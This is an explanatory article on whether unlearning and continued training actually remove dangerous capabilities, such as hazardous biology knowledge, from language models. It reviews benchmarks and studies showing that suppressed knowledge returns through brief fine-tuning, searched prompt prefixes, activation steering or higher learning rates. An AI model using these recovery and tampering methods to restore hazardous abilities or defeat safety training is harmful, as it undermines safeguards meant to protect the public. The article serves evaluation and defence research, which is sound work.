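# Trusting reports that continued training removed a dangerous AI capability

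## What does it mean to say that training removed a dangerous ability?

In AI safety, a dangerous capability is a model ability that would materially help someone cause severe harm, such as by making a biological weapon or breaking into a power company's network. Developers test for these abilities during training and before release. Sometimes they report that an ability has declined, either because a test score that was high earlier in training is now low or because a further round of training lowered it. How reassuring such a report should be depends on what declined, and people use "removed" to mean several different things.

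A language model is a large collection of numbers, called weights, that determine how it continues a given text. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes Beam, a model with about 501 billion weights. During pretraining, the developer's software adjusts the weights in small steps so that the model gets better at predicting the next piece of an enormous body of text (for Beam, 23.8 trillion words and word fragments). Developers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on smaller, chosen datasets so that it writes working code, for example, or turns down harmful requests. Along the way, they save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, and test them. A decline "between checkpoints" is a drop in test results from one of these copies to another.

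Unlearning is an attempt to remove knowledge from a model by training it further. Nobody can delete a subject such as virology directly from the weights, because the same weights serve many subjects. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu et al., 2025) describes the goal as a model that no longer exhibits or retains the unwanted knowledge and performs as well as before on everything unrelated. Reports of removal are hard to trust largely because an ordinary test only shows whether the model exhibits the knowledge, and a model can retain knowledge it doesn't exhibit.

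### Measuring hazardous ability

A common test is WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark*. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, including 1,273 on biology. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%. Because a public list of truly dangerous questions would help attackers, WMDP instead covers knowledge that precedes hazardous knowledge, is closely related to it or is a component of it. Li and colleagues withheld 122 biology questions that they considered too sensitive to publish, and used them to check the public ones. The model they tested scored about as well on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning.

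They also proposed an unlearning method, RMU, whose results are a good example of a reported decline. RMU trains a model so that hazardous text disrupts its internal activity, while its activity on ordinary text stays as it was. The biology score of Zephyr-7B, a small open model, fell from 63.7% to 31.2%. Its score on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%, although its scores in introductory virology and computer security dropped sharply. Li and colleagues were fairly careful about what they had shown, writing that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it" because it altered only three layers of the network.

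The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives WMDP biology scores between 78% and 86% for four more recent open models. Li and colleagues themselves warned that a model with a high score may still be unable to combine its knowledge into the sequence of steps that a weapon requires. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points out that some of a high score may also come from contamination, because a model can look more able than it is if its training data contained something close to the test questions.

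Developers have therefore added tests that more closely resemble laboratory work. Amazon's *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) reports a WMDP biology score of 84% and also describes a test in which the model must find the one error that would ruin a laboratory procedure. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes troubleshooting questions based on procedures that PhD biologists had carried out themselves and that nobody could find online.

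These are still written exams, and Reflection AI's results suggest that a model can score well on an exam without giving much practical help, which makes it hard to treat the score as a direct measure of danger. On a test of laboratory knowledge about human pathogens, Beam scored 61% and Kimi K3, a rival open model, scored 60%. A score of 31% beats the median specialist. Reflection AI then gave twenty people without scientific training five hours to write a laboratory plan for a dangerous virus, half of them with an early checkpoint of Beam and half with Kimi K3. Seventeen of the twenty scored zero. The sample was tiny and nobody tried the plans in a laboratory, so the trial cannot settle how much either model would help a determined novice.

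A claim that training removed a dangerous ability depends on inferring safety from a low score. Li and colleagues thought that a model with a low WMDP score "likely" lacks the knowledge to help with malicious use. That seems reasonable for a model that never scored well, but there are other explanations for a low score if the model used to score well.

### Three causes of a lower score

An invented model, Heron, answers 64% of the WMDP biology questions correctly at one checkpoint and 27% at a later one. If Heron knows some share of the answers and guesses at the rest, that share is (score − 25) ÷ 75, so it has fallen from about 52% to about 3%. With 1,273 questions, the margin of error around 27% is roughly 2.4 points either way, so the later Heron is statistically indistinguishable from a model that guesses every answer. The drop is real, but the score alone doesn't show what changed in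 the model.

Heron may still have the knowledge and be refusing to use it. Many tests count a refusal as a wrong answer, so a model that refuses can score as low as one that doesn't know. Reflection AI separated refusals from wrong answers on only one of its four biology knowledge tests. On that test, Beam's accuracy was 37.9% over all questions and 39.8% over those it answered. The difference is small because Beam refused only 4.9% of the time, but it would be larger for a model that refused more often. If Heron knew as much as before but declined 58% of the questions, regardless of topic, it would also score 27%. Li and colleagues partly avoided this problem by checking which of the four answer letters the model gave the highest probability, instead of waiting for a written reply. They accepted that an unlearned model might keep the knowledge and refuse to use it, so they also ran tests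 on its internal activity.

The ability may instead be latent, meaning that ordinary tests no longer show it but the weights still support it, so the model can regain it with much less training than it would need to learn it from scratch. Suppose a woman spoke Portuguese until she was nine and now can't order a coffee in it. She isn't pretending, but after two weeks in Lisbon she can chat with the neighbours, while a beginner who travelled with her is still learning greetings. A vocabulary test on their first morning would have given them similar scores.

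The remaining possibility is that the ability is gone. Someone who moved out of a flat twenty years ago has usually forgotten the code to the front door and would have to learn it just as a stranger would. Similarly, an ability is gone from a model if restoring it takes as much effort as teaching it to a comparable model that never had it. Nobody can work out a door code from general knowledge, but a model may be able to work out some of what it has lost from what it has kept, so it can lose particular facts and still have the ability they served. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model that has unlearned a specific chemical synthesis and reconstructs it from harmless chemistry.

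Several of these causes can be present in one model, and a fault in the test can look like any of them. In Reflection AI's testing, some models copied a stray dollar sign from the answer template, and the grading software would have treated correct answers as missing if the team hadn't removed the sign first.

### Declines that nobody aimed at, and declines that somebody did

Suppose that Heron's developer spent the summer making it better at programming, reran the safety tests in the autumn and found that the biology score had fallen, though nobody had tried to lower it. The developer would not know why it fell, and the next round of training might reverse the decline, also unintentionally. Something similar happened with Beam, though it involved willingness to help and not ability. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a good mark,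 raised the safety-trained version's refusal of harmful requests by 8.3% in relative terms. A later stage merged that version with a separately trained, more capable one, and refusal fell back by 4.4%. Reflection AI saw the same rise and fall repeatedly across its training rounds. A measurement taken at the high point would have been accurate, but for a version of the model that was not released.

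The other kind of decline is deliberate. Unlearning is the clearest case, and Anthropic has said that it "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the cyber capabilities of its model Claude Opus 4.7 during training. Here the developer at least knows what it did and can repeat it. But a low score is weaker evidence of removal when the training pushed towards that score, or towards something very close to it. Li and colleagues did not train on the WMDP questions, but for biology they trained on papers that the question writers had used. Researchers still commonly use such scores to report success. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), for example, measures forgetting by the drop in WMDP accuracy and side effects by how well MMLU accuracy holds up.

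### Four claims a developer might make

When Heron's developer announces that the biology ability is down, it could be asserting any of four things.

The weakest is the *score claim*, that Heron scores low when tested in the ordinary way. Only a careful rerun of the same test that came out near 64%, or the discovery that the grading software had misread the answers, would refute it. The claim is true whether Heron is refusing, has a latent ability, or has really lost the ability, so it is easy to establish but rather uninformative.

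The *prompting claim* adds that the score stays low under the best known prompting and tools, with the weights unchanged. A single rewording of the questions, set of worked examples or search tool that raised Heron's score to 55% would refute it. If the claim holds, simple refusal becomes a less likely explanation, because prompting can often persuade a model that is merely unwilling. But the claim provides little evidence about latency. The woman in Lisbon needed practice, and no better way of asking on the first morning would have got her to speak Portuguese. The claim also covers only the methods that people have found so far.

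The *tampering claim* is that the score stays low even after someone changes the model, by fine-tuning it or interfering with its internal activity, within a stated attack budget. The budget is the attacker's data, computing power, expertise and number of tries, and the claim has no definite content without one. Heron's developer might say that no fine-tuning run on up to 10,000 documents and 100 hours of processor time takes the score above 35%. A single run within those limits that reached 60% would refute the claim, however many others had failed. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, apply the same standard when they define recovery time. For one attack, it is the number of training steps until the model's error on the target material falls below a chosen threshold, and for a family of attacks,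 it is the recovery time of the fastest.

The last claim is the *removal claim*, that restoring the ability takes as much work as teaching it to a comparable model that never had it. To test it, the developer needs a second model trained the same way as Heron but without the hazardous biology. If that model needs 50 million words of fine-tuning to reach 60% and Heron needs only 2 million, the removal claim is false, and the difference of 48 million roughly measures what Heron's weights had kept. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) makes this kind of comparison using medical knowledge as a harmless substitute, counting how much fine-tuning text differently trained models need to reach the same level. The need for a comparison model is easy to overlook. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) mentions earlier work on Evo 2, a model of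 genomes whose developers had left certain viruses out of its training data. Fine-tuning on the missing viruses improved some of the worrying abilities, but nobody had an Evo 2 trained with those viruses included, so the effect of leaving them out could not be measured.

The removal claim is the strongest of the four claims about what the weights contain. But a model that meets it isn't necessarily safer than one that meets the tampering claim, because the removal claim only compares Heron with its twin and sets no minimum effort for learning the biology. If the twin could learn the biology in an afternoon, Heron could too, and the removal claim would still be true even though anyone could make Heron dangerous that quickly.

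### What this changes about a release

Which claim a developer needs depends on what it plans to do with the model. If it keeps the weights on its own servers and users can only type prompts, a well-tested claim that prompting can't bring out the ability covers most of what those users could try. Li and colleagues mainly had this setting in mind. They excluded fine-tuning after unlearning from their threat model, reasoning that a company serving its own model can always apply the unlearning last.

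Publishing the weights takes that option away. Anyone can then fine-tune the model, and Barez and colleagues cite several studies in which a few examples were enough to restore unlearned knowledge. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) holds that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model has to include malicious fine-tuning. *ABC-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on biological tasks, adds that the developer cannot take such a release back. Reflection AI judged Beam by whether it would add to the risk from comparable open models already in circulation. A developer who applied that standard to Heron would first have to decide whether to compare the current model, which scores 27%, or the earlier one, which scored 64%. If the ability is only latent, anyone who downloads the current model may be able to restore the earlier score with a little fine-tuning.

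## Why can test scores fall while the ability stays in the weights?

Training adjusts a model's weights based only on its outputs. For each example, the software measures how far the model's answer was from the target and calculates which small change to each weight would reduce the error. Once the answers match the targets, the changes shrink to almost nothing. Suppose Heron used to answer a virology question correctly and fine-tuning now pushes it towards a wrong answer. A small change late in the computation may be enough to make the answer wrong. The earlier layers that worked out the correct answer can stay mostly the same, because training doesn't reward removing what they compute.

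### Models that learned to count letters

This explanation is hard to check on a commercial model because nobody has a full list of what such a model can do. In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) instead studied tiny models whose abilities they had chosen. One was a network of about 3 million weights that learned to count how often a given letter appeared in a string. In the most informative version, the network had to count the letter "a" in 999 of every 1,000 exercises and "b" in only one.

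Jain and colleagues then fine-tuned the network to count "b", using strings that always contained exactly one more "b" than "a". The network could answer correctly every time by counting "a" as before and adding one. They call a small transformation that training adds on top of an existing ability a *wrapper*. When they tested the network on counting "a" again, it did badly, so an ordinary test would have suggested that the skill was lost.

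The count of "a" was still inside the network. The team fitted probes, which are simple formulas that try to read one quantity from a network's internal activity. After gentle fine-tuning, the probes found the count in much the same layers as before. Deleting only 5 to 15 neurons made the network count "a" well again and count "b" worse. This is difficult to explain unless the skill had survived, because deleting neurons can't teach a network to count.

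They also retrained the network on its old task, which they call reverse fine-tuning, and compared it with a network that had only learned to count "b". Testing the removal claim requires this kind of comparison. The network that had once counted "a" did so perfectly again after about 3,000 training steps, while the comparison network needed about 4,500 and succeeded only at the higher of two learning rates. So the surviving skill saved roughly a third of the steps, a real but modest reduction. When the original training had included much more practice with "b", recovery took only 100 to 1,000 steps.

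This fine-tuning taught a new skill without trying to destroy the old one, so Jain and colleagues also tested fine-tuning that targeted the old skill. They trained the network to give the wrong count, the number of "b"s, whenever the exercise asked for "a". The old skill came back about as quickly as in the other experiments, and probes still found it.

In another version, the pretraining data contained three symbols that all meant "count". Fine-tuning with one symbol left the network unable to count "a" in response to that symbol. It still counted perfectly in response to the other two if pretraining had included enough practice with "b". A tester who knew only the first symbol would have missed the remaining ability.

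The learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the weights, partly determines how much of the old computation survives. When the team fine-tuned at a hundredth of the average pretraining rate, the probes kept finding the old count. At a tenth, the probes did worse on the network that had rarely practised "b". The team also studied networks made by translating a hand-written counting program directly into weights, which let them see exactly which letters the network was attending to. In these networks, a higher learning rate changed the computation only when the number of "a"s gave no clue to the number of "b"s, which made the old skill useless as a shortcut.

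These two results aren't directly comparable, because the old skill was a useful shortcut in the first case and useless in the second. But both are evidence that training doesn't always just add a wrapper. Forceful enough training can change the underlying computation, although Jain and colleagues note that developers commonly use small learning rates.

Somewhat larger models, with 91 million weights, gave a similar but noisier result. These models wrote children's stories, with a plot twist on request, and the team fine-tuned them in six ways to stop producing twists. Only two of the six versions fell to 12% twists, the rate of a comparison model that had never seen a twist. The other four still produced twists more often, so retraining had less to restore. After 30 steps of retraining, the two versions that had fallen to 12% produced twists in 56% and 44% of their stories, against 31% for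 the comparison model. By 3,000 steps, all three produced twists at about the same rate. All but one of the published percentages match a whole number of stories out of sixteen, so the samples may have been very small.

### Where unlearning leaves its mark

In 2024, researchers looked for the same pattern in language models that people actually use. Each layer of such a model has an attention component, which gathers information from earlier words, and a feed-forward component, which researchers often treat as a store of facts. The output of the store is a weighted sum:

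output = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + mₙvₙ

Each *v* is a fixed list of numbers, learned in training, that encodes some piece of knowledge. Each *m* is a coefficient that the model computes from the current input to set how strongly the matching *v* contributes. Unlearning has to change the *v*s to change the stored knowledge, because changing only the *m*s leaves the knowledge in place and stops the model from using it.

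Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, tested this on two open models with about 7 billion weights each, using two common fine-tuning methods to unlearn ten well-known concepts per model. They then restored parts of the original model, five neighbouring layers at a time, and scored how closely the output returned to the original, from 0 (no closer than the unlearned model) to 1 (a perfect match). Restoring the *v*s scored below 0.001. Restoring the *m*s in just the last two or three layers scored 0.8 or more, and restoring the *m*s and the attention component's activity together reached a peak above 0.9.

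The near-zero score for the *v*s would prove little by itself, because restoring knowledge doesn't help a model that still doesn't use it. The high scores are the main evidence, because they show that with the right coefficients, the model could reproduce most of the original output using its own *v*s as unlearning had left them.

But the coefficients came from the original model, which had already computed much of the answer before its last layers, so the patched model got some help with the answer as well as access to its own knowledge. An attacker who had only the unlearned model couldn't copy those coefficients. The experiment is therefore good evidence about where unlearning changed the model, but much weaker evidence about how easily an attacker could reverse those changes.

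Hong and colleagues also found that the more thoroughly they made models unlearn a concept, the more the models' answers to unrelated questions changed. That fits their explanation, since a change in how a model retrieves knowledge is likely to affect more than one subject.

*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) examines attempts to remove hazardous knowledge from Zephyr-7B. It compares RMU, which had lowered the model's WMDP biology score, with another unlearning method, NPO, and with ordinary training to refuse. For each method, deleting a small set of weights, between 0.9% and 2.4% of the total, restored part of the lost score.

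They also found that each method had shifted the model's internal activity in a consistent direction at each layer. Cancelling that shift while the model ran, with the weights unchanged, brought back essentially everything RMU had suppressed, but considerably less of what NPO had suppressed. Neither procedure trains the model on biology, so, as with the letter-counting network, whatever came back must have been in the weights already.

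Different "unlearning" methods make different internal changes to a model. Łucki and colleagues saw signs that NPO does something deeper than suppression, though their version of it also did more damage to the model's general knowledge. RMU, which altered only three layers, looks much more like suppression that leaves the ability in place.

### Declines that nobody aimed at

If Heron's biology score fell after a summer of training on programming, the usual explanation would be interference. Weight changes that improve its programming can disrupt something its biology answers relied on.

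Rosati and colleagues give the example of a model with a single weight, θ, which is also its output. One harmful example has a label Y, which is either +1 or −1, and every safe example has the label 0. The loss, which measures the error, is ½(θ − label)². Each training step moves θ towards the label by a fixed fraction (the step size) of the remaining distance.

Let θ start at 0, the step size be 0.1 and Y be +1. Training on the harmful example moves θ to 0.1. Each safe example after that multiplies θ by 0.9, so after 50 of them it is 0.1 × 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.0005. Judged by its output, the model is now almost identical to one that never saw the harmful example. Yet θ is still above zero, and it would have been below zero if Y had been −1, so anyone who checks the sign learns the label with certainty. (This holds for exact arithmetic. A computer that rounds its numbers could eventually lose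 the trace.)

Now someone fine-tunes the model on the harmful example again and stops when the loss is 0.01 or less. With a step size of 0.5, each step halves the distance to the label, which quarters the loss. The table shows how many steps are needed at that step size and at a much smaller one.

| Harmful example | θ before fine-tuning | Loss before fine-tuning | Steps at step size 0.5 | Steps at step size 0.01 |
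|---|---|---|---|---|
| Came last | 0.1 | 0.405 | 3 | 185 |
| Came before 50 safe examples | 0.0005 | 0.499 | 3 | 195 |
| Never appeared | 0 | 0.5 | 3 | 195 |

At the larger step size, all three models recover in three steps. At the smaller one, the model that saw the harmful example last recovers ten steps sooner because its output starts a little closer to the label. The model with the faded trace recovers no faster than a model that never saw the example, even though the label can still be identified perfectly from the trace.

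So the output can be tiny while the weight still holds complete information. The example gives no reason to think that stored information speeds recovery, which is one difficulty for safety guarantees based on how much information remains. In this example, the distance from the output to the label determines the recovery time. A single weight also can't contain half-finished machinery like that which survived in the letter-counting network, so the example can't show how much such machinery would help.

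Rosati and colleagues also tested how training order affects a small language model with 160 million weights. They inserted the same block of practice on a target task at different points in a stream of ordinary text, then measured how long the model took to regain the task. Recovery tended to be faster when the block came later, with less ordinary training after it. For sorting news stories by topic, the difference was large only when the block came near the end of the stream.

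Ordinary training doesn't always weaken a memory steadily. In *Reawakening knowledge*, Yang, Jones and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a model with a billion weights on 100 news articles, one after another, going through the list five times in the same order. After the model trained on the first article, its loss on that article rose as it trained on the others, as expected from interference. But on the second pass, the loss began to fall at around the sixtieth article. Before the model saw the first article again, it had undone more than half of its forgetting. When Yang and colleagues shuffled the order on each pass, the loss kept rising.

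Their explanation is that articles next to each other in the cycle develop similar representations inside the model, so training on one also helps with its neighbours. The weights of the last layer followed a spiral, with one loop for each pass through the list, and moved back towards their earlier position as each article was about to come up again. The effect increased sharply between models of 160 million and 410 million weights and was even stronger in larger ones, up to 2.8 billion.

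A score can therefore fall from one checkpoint to the next and later rise again with no further training on the subject. This pattern is unlikely in pretraining, because developers normally shuffle the data. Training that alternates between the same few stages, such as programming, then safety, then programming again, is somewhat closer to the experiment. But Yang and colleagues did not test that kind of training, and they measured only memory for particular articles.

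How a model acquired an ability also affects how well the ability survives later training. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 135 million weights on general web text, and for some models they mixed in part of a music dataset. They then trained all the models on the music dataset until performance stopped improving, and finally fine-tuned them on chemistry. Just before the chemistry stage, the models were almost equally good at music, but those that had seen more music data during pretraining lost less of that ability afterward.

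Extra practice cannot be the whole reason. In a further experiment, Feng and colleagues showed every model the music data exactly once and varied only how much of it came early. Models that saw more of it early did worse at music before the chemistry stage and better after it. The general advantage of early exposure also appeared in models with a billion weights, and when the early data taught the model to follow instructions instead of music.

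Feng and colleagues explain this with a simplified linear network, which learns the strongest patterns in its data first and never learns the weakest. Suppose music has a pattern with strength β and makes up a fraction α of the pretraining data. The network learns this pattern as a separate feature if its effective strength, αβ, is above a threshold. Chemistry data never activates the feature, so chemistry training doesn't change it. Without early exposure to music, the feature stays at zero even during later music training, and the network can get better at music only by adjusting features that other subjects share. Chemistry training then overwrites those adjustments. In this model, the network without early exposure loses what it had learned about music and doesn't keep an intact ability under a wrapper.

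### From letters and music to virology

Extending the letter-counting results to hazardous abilities requires a fairly small inference when the unlearning was deliberate. Łucki and colleagues found suppressed knowledge on the WMDP biology questions themselves, and their findings closely resemble the letter-counting results. Their evidence covers one model with 7 billion weights and a multiple-choice test. Counting letters is also a single, well-defined computation, whereas troubleshooting a laboratory procedure draws on many facts and skills, most of which ordinary biology also needs. A model that is still good at ordinary biology has probably kept most of those shared facts and skills, but deleting a few neurons would not necessarily bring the whole ability back.

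There is less evidence on accidental declines, because none of these experiments followed a hazardous ability that fell by accident and then tried to restore it. Feng and colleagues measured how much survives later training, not how easily a lost ability returns, and they did not study reinforcement learning. Still, their result suggests that Heron would forget less if its knowledge of virology came from papers scattered through its pretraining data, since similar early exposure made the music models forget less. In that case, a fall in the biology score from 64% to 27% after a summer of training on programming would be rather surprising, and Heron's developer should check for refusals and grading faults before attributing it to forgetting.

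## How much has come back when researchers tried to restore removed abilities?

Li and colleagues themselves found in 2024 that fine-tuning could undo RMU. According to Łucki and colleagues, an RMU-treated model regained its hazardous abilities after fine-tuning on all the papers that RMU had used as examples of what to forget. So RMU could not support a claim that a model would resist tampering by anyone who had those papers. But the papers cover much of the material in the WMDP questions, so it is unclear whether the fine-tuning restored access to knowledge still in the weights or taught the subject again.

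Łucki and colleagues reduced this uncertainty by fine-tuning the same three versions of Zephyr-7B on text that should teach almost nothing hazardous. The text came from the "retain set", the material that unlearning is supposed to leave alone, such as general biology. One version had been trained with RMU and another with NPO (negative preference optimisation), which teaches a model to give hazardous answers a low probability. The third had only learned to refuse, through a method called DPO. The table gives WMDP biology scores before and after fine-tuning on just ten samples from the retain set.

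| Method | Original score | After the method | After ten harmless samples | Share of lost points regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 64.4% | 29.9% | 61.6% | 92% |
| NPO | 64.4% | 29.5% | 52.7% | 66% |
| DPO (refusal only) | 64.4% | 27.9% | 57.0% | 80% |

After training on ten samples of ordinary text, the RMU model got about 400 more questions right. Ten such samples can't contain 400 answers about hazardous biology, so nearly all of that knowledge must have been in the weights already. RMU also did worse than plain refusal training, which doesn't aim to remove knowledge. With 1,000 samples, all three models regained their full original scores. This is slightly weaker evidence that the knowledge was still in the weights, since 1,000 samples of general biology might teach a model some of what WMDP covers.

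Łucki and colleagues also restored part of the score without changing the weights. They searched for a string of text that would raise accuracy when placed before a question, tuning it on only six questions. The best strings raised accuracy to 53.9% for RMU, 46.0% for NPO and 49.0% for DPO. Searching for such a string requires access to the weights, but anyone who can type a prompt can use it afterwards. These results refute the prompting claim for all three models, as well as the tampering claim.

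### Telling recovery from relearning

Suppose a man says he has forgotten the birthdays of his twenty cousins. His sister tells him sixteen of them and asks for the other four. Knowing one cousin's birthday doesn't help him guess another's, so if he gets all four right, he must have remembered them rather than learned them from her.

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) applies the same idea to unlearned models. Deeb and Roger make a model unlearn a set of facts, retrain it on some of them and test it on the rest. The method only works if the facts are independent, meaning that knowing some of them doesn't help to work out the others. They used the years of twentieth-century events, groups of MMLU exam questions on separate subjects, and a version of WMDP with most of the overlapping questions removed. In each case, they retrained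 the model on 628 questions and tested it on 157 others.

They applied three unlearning methods to Llama 3, an open model with 8 billion weights: RMU, training on wrong answers, and gradient difference, which raises the model's error on unwanted text while keeping it low on other text. They measured the result with a ratio:

recovery rate = (accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining) ÷ (accuracy of the original model after the same retraining)

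Both accuracies are for the held-out facts. The original model goes through the same retraining, so any benefit from practising the question format should raise both accuracies in the ratio. For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method, as long as the unlearning had reduced the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5%.

The 88% figure somewhat overstates how much knowledge came back, because a model can get some answers right by guessing. If the original model scored 64%, as Heron did at its earlier checkpoint, a model that recovered nothing would still score about 25% by guessing, which is a recovery rate of 39%. A recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 56%, which is still roughly four fifths of the original's knowledge after allowing for guesses.

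Deeb and Roger tested whether stronger unlearning would remove the facts. They made RMU so strong that the model's accuracy on material it was supposed to keep fell to 25%, which ruined it for ordinary use. Held-out accuracy after retraining stayed high, so RMU had not removed the facts.

Results differed for facts the model had learned more recently. Deeb and Roger invented people with random birth years, taught them to the model by fine-tuning and then had it unlearn them. RMU again left most of the information recoverable, but gradient difference and training on wrong answers both had recovery rates below 35%. Guessing alone can produce such a rate, so perhaps almost nothing came back. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning stores facts superficially, which makes them easier to erase. This fits the finding of Feng and colleagues that later training overwrites an ability more easily when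 the model acquired it late. The explanation is tentative because there was only one dataset of this kind. Still, the result is a good reason to distrust an unlearning method that has succeeded only at removing facts its developers had just added, since most hazardous knowledge comes from pretraining.

A model that had never learned the invented birthdays reached at most 31.2% on the held-out ones after retraining on the others, so the retraining itself taught it very little about the held-out birthdays.

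The test has two limitations. The first is that retraining on some facts reveals others only if the unlearning hid them all in a similar way. If it hid each fact in a separate part of the network, the held-out score could stay low even though the facts were still in the weights. To build a difficult case, Deeb and Roger made a model hide some invented birthdays while still answering questions about others. Retraining raised its accuracy on the hidden ones from 35% back to 83%, which is encouraging, although they had constructed the hiding themselves. The second limitation is that skills are hard to split into independent facts. Someone who practises finding faults in sixteen laboratory procedures will probably be better at the next four, even if they had never done it before, so a higher held-out score may reflect new learning.

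### When the difference matters

If Heron can answer questions about facts that were not in its retraining data and could not be inferred from it, some of the original knowledge is still in the weights. That would seriously weaken the claim that continued training removed the capability.

Deeb and Roger define removal even more strictly. In their example, the fact to be removed is whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. A method has fully removed the answer only if the weights after unlearning would not be predictably different had the true year been the other one, which means the mutual information between the weights and the answer must be zero. The one-weight model with the faded trace meets the removal claim but fails this standard, because the sign of its weight reveals the label. Researchers need the stricter standard to tell whether the information is gone,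 while a developer who wants to know how hard misuse would be needs the weaker one.

A misuse assessment mainly depends on how hard the removed ability is to recover. If somebody can take Heron from 27% to 60% in an afternoon, the potential harm is the same whether the training revived old knowledge or taught it afresh. The distinction still affects how hard recovery is, because it changes what data an attacker needs. Reviving a latent ability may take ten samples of harmless biology, which anyone can find, while teaching the ability takes material that contains it, and collecting that material could be the hardest part.

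### Eight methods against eleven attacks

Each of these early studies covered only a few unlearning methods. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, compared eight methods on the same model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They saved eight checkpoints from each method and added one published model, which made 65 unlearned models. They ran eleven attacks on these models, five that changed only the prompt and six that changed the weights or the internal activity. The table shows the checkpoint from each method that best combined a low biology score with good general performance. The last column is a score out of 10 for the quality of longer written answers.

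| Method | WMDP biology score | After best prompt attack | After best tampering attack | Written answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 1.3 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 32% | 39% | 64% | 7.1 |
| Representation noising (RepNoise) | 29% | 30% | 65% | 7.1 |
| Erasure of language memory (ELM) | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
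| Representation rerouting (RR) | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| Tamper attack resistance (TAR) | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |
| Pullback and project (PB&J) | 31% | 32% | 64% | 7.8 |

The gap between the two attack columns is the most useful result for anyone reading a developer's safety report. The best of five prompt attacks raised the RR model from 26% to 28%, so a developer who ran only those attacks could have made the prompting claim in good faith. Tampering raised the same model to 66%. The best tampering attack added 31 to 47 points for every method except TAR, whereas the best prompt attack never added more than 14. Che and colleagues report that 16 steps of fine-tuning were enough to undo leading methods.

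TAR seems to be the exception, but it also badly damaged the model's general abilities. It trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks so that later attacks of the same kind will have less effect, and no attack raised the model's score above 36%. However, the model's written answers scored 1.2 out of 10, and Che and colleagues found that it often struggled to write fluently at all. This makes it hard to give TAR much credit for keeping dangerous knowledge out of reach, because it did the same to most other knowledge. Gradient difference damaged the model about as badly without making it resistant to attacks.

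The strongest attacks in this benchmark fine-tuned on biology papers, some from the same collection that the unlearning had targeted. The table therefore shows how easily the ability came back, but it can't cleanly separate recovering old knowledge from learning it again. A return to 71% within a few steps is much more likely if the model still had the knowledge, but only a comparison with a model that never had that knowledge would show how much was learned from the papers.

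Che and colleagues also suggest that tampering tests are useful even when a developer doesn't plan to release the weights. Across their models, fine-tuning attacks restored more of the removed abilities than the best prompt attacks did, and the success of the two kinds of attack was correlated. A developer can therefore fine-tune the model and treat the result as a cautious estimate of what prompts not yet invented might restore. The estimate is empirical, so a new kind of prompt could still exceed it.

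A later toolkit, *TamperBench* (2026), collects many tampering attacks and tests them under common procedures. It measures how readily a tampered model complies with harmful requests and how well it does on general exams. These measurements are better evidence of whether refusals survive tampering than of whether removed knowledge returns.

### Changing the learning rate

Some unlearning methods seem to resist fine-tuning until someone tries different fine-tuning settings. Deeb and Roger found this with RepNoise, which is meant to make fine-tuning harder by adding noise to a model's internal representation of harmful text. When they searched longer for good settings, they restored as much accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the original model.

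In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models treated with nine established unlearning methods. They trained each at five learning rates, the highest 30 times the lowest, and counted the fine-tuning steps until its score on the WMDP biology benchmark passed 60%.

At the lowest learning rate, seven of the nine methods kept the score below 60% for 510 steps. TAR's score rose only from 29.0% to 30.7%. A team that tested only this rate could have reported that its claim of tamper resistance had survived a long attack. At five times that rate, the TAR model reached 61% in about 126 steps. At the highest rate, all nine models passed 60% within 20 to 66 steps, so none of the methods withstood the full sweep, which tested only four more learning rates.

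The untreated model used for comparison began at only 48% and also rose past 60%, in 10 steps at the highest rate. Che and colleagues had measured 70% for a close relative of it, so the low starting score may come from how the test posed or graded the questions, and some of the improvement may be practice with the format. Because fine-tuning also improved a model that had not been made to forget anything, the table of results is much better evidence of how much fine-tuning is needed to restore the ability than of what knowledge remained in the weights.

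At the highest learning rate, unlearning multiplied the number of training steps needed to restore the ability by between two and seven. But that increase is trivial when it means 66 steps instead of 10. A model whose training data had been filtered from the start needed about 126 steps at the same rate, but it was a different model, so it isn't the matched comparison that the removal claim requires.

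### Methods designed to resist retraining

Researchers have responded with methods aimed at preventing recovery. For *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (2025), Sondej, Yang and colleagues first ran hundreds of small experiments. Nearly every technique they tried raised the model's error on the unwanted text, but retraining usually lowered it again quickly.

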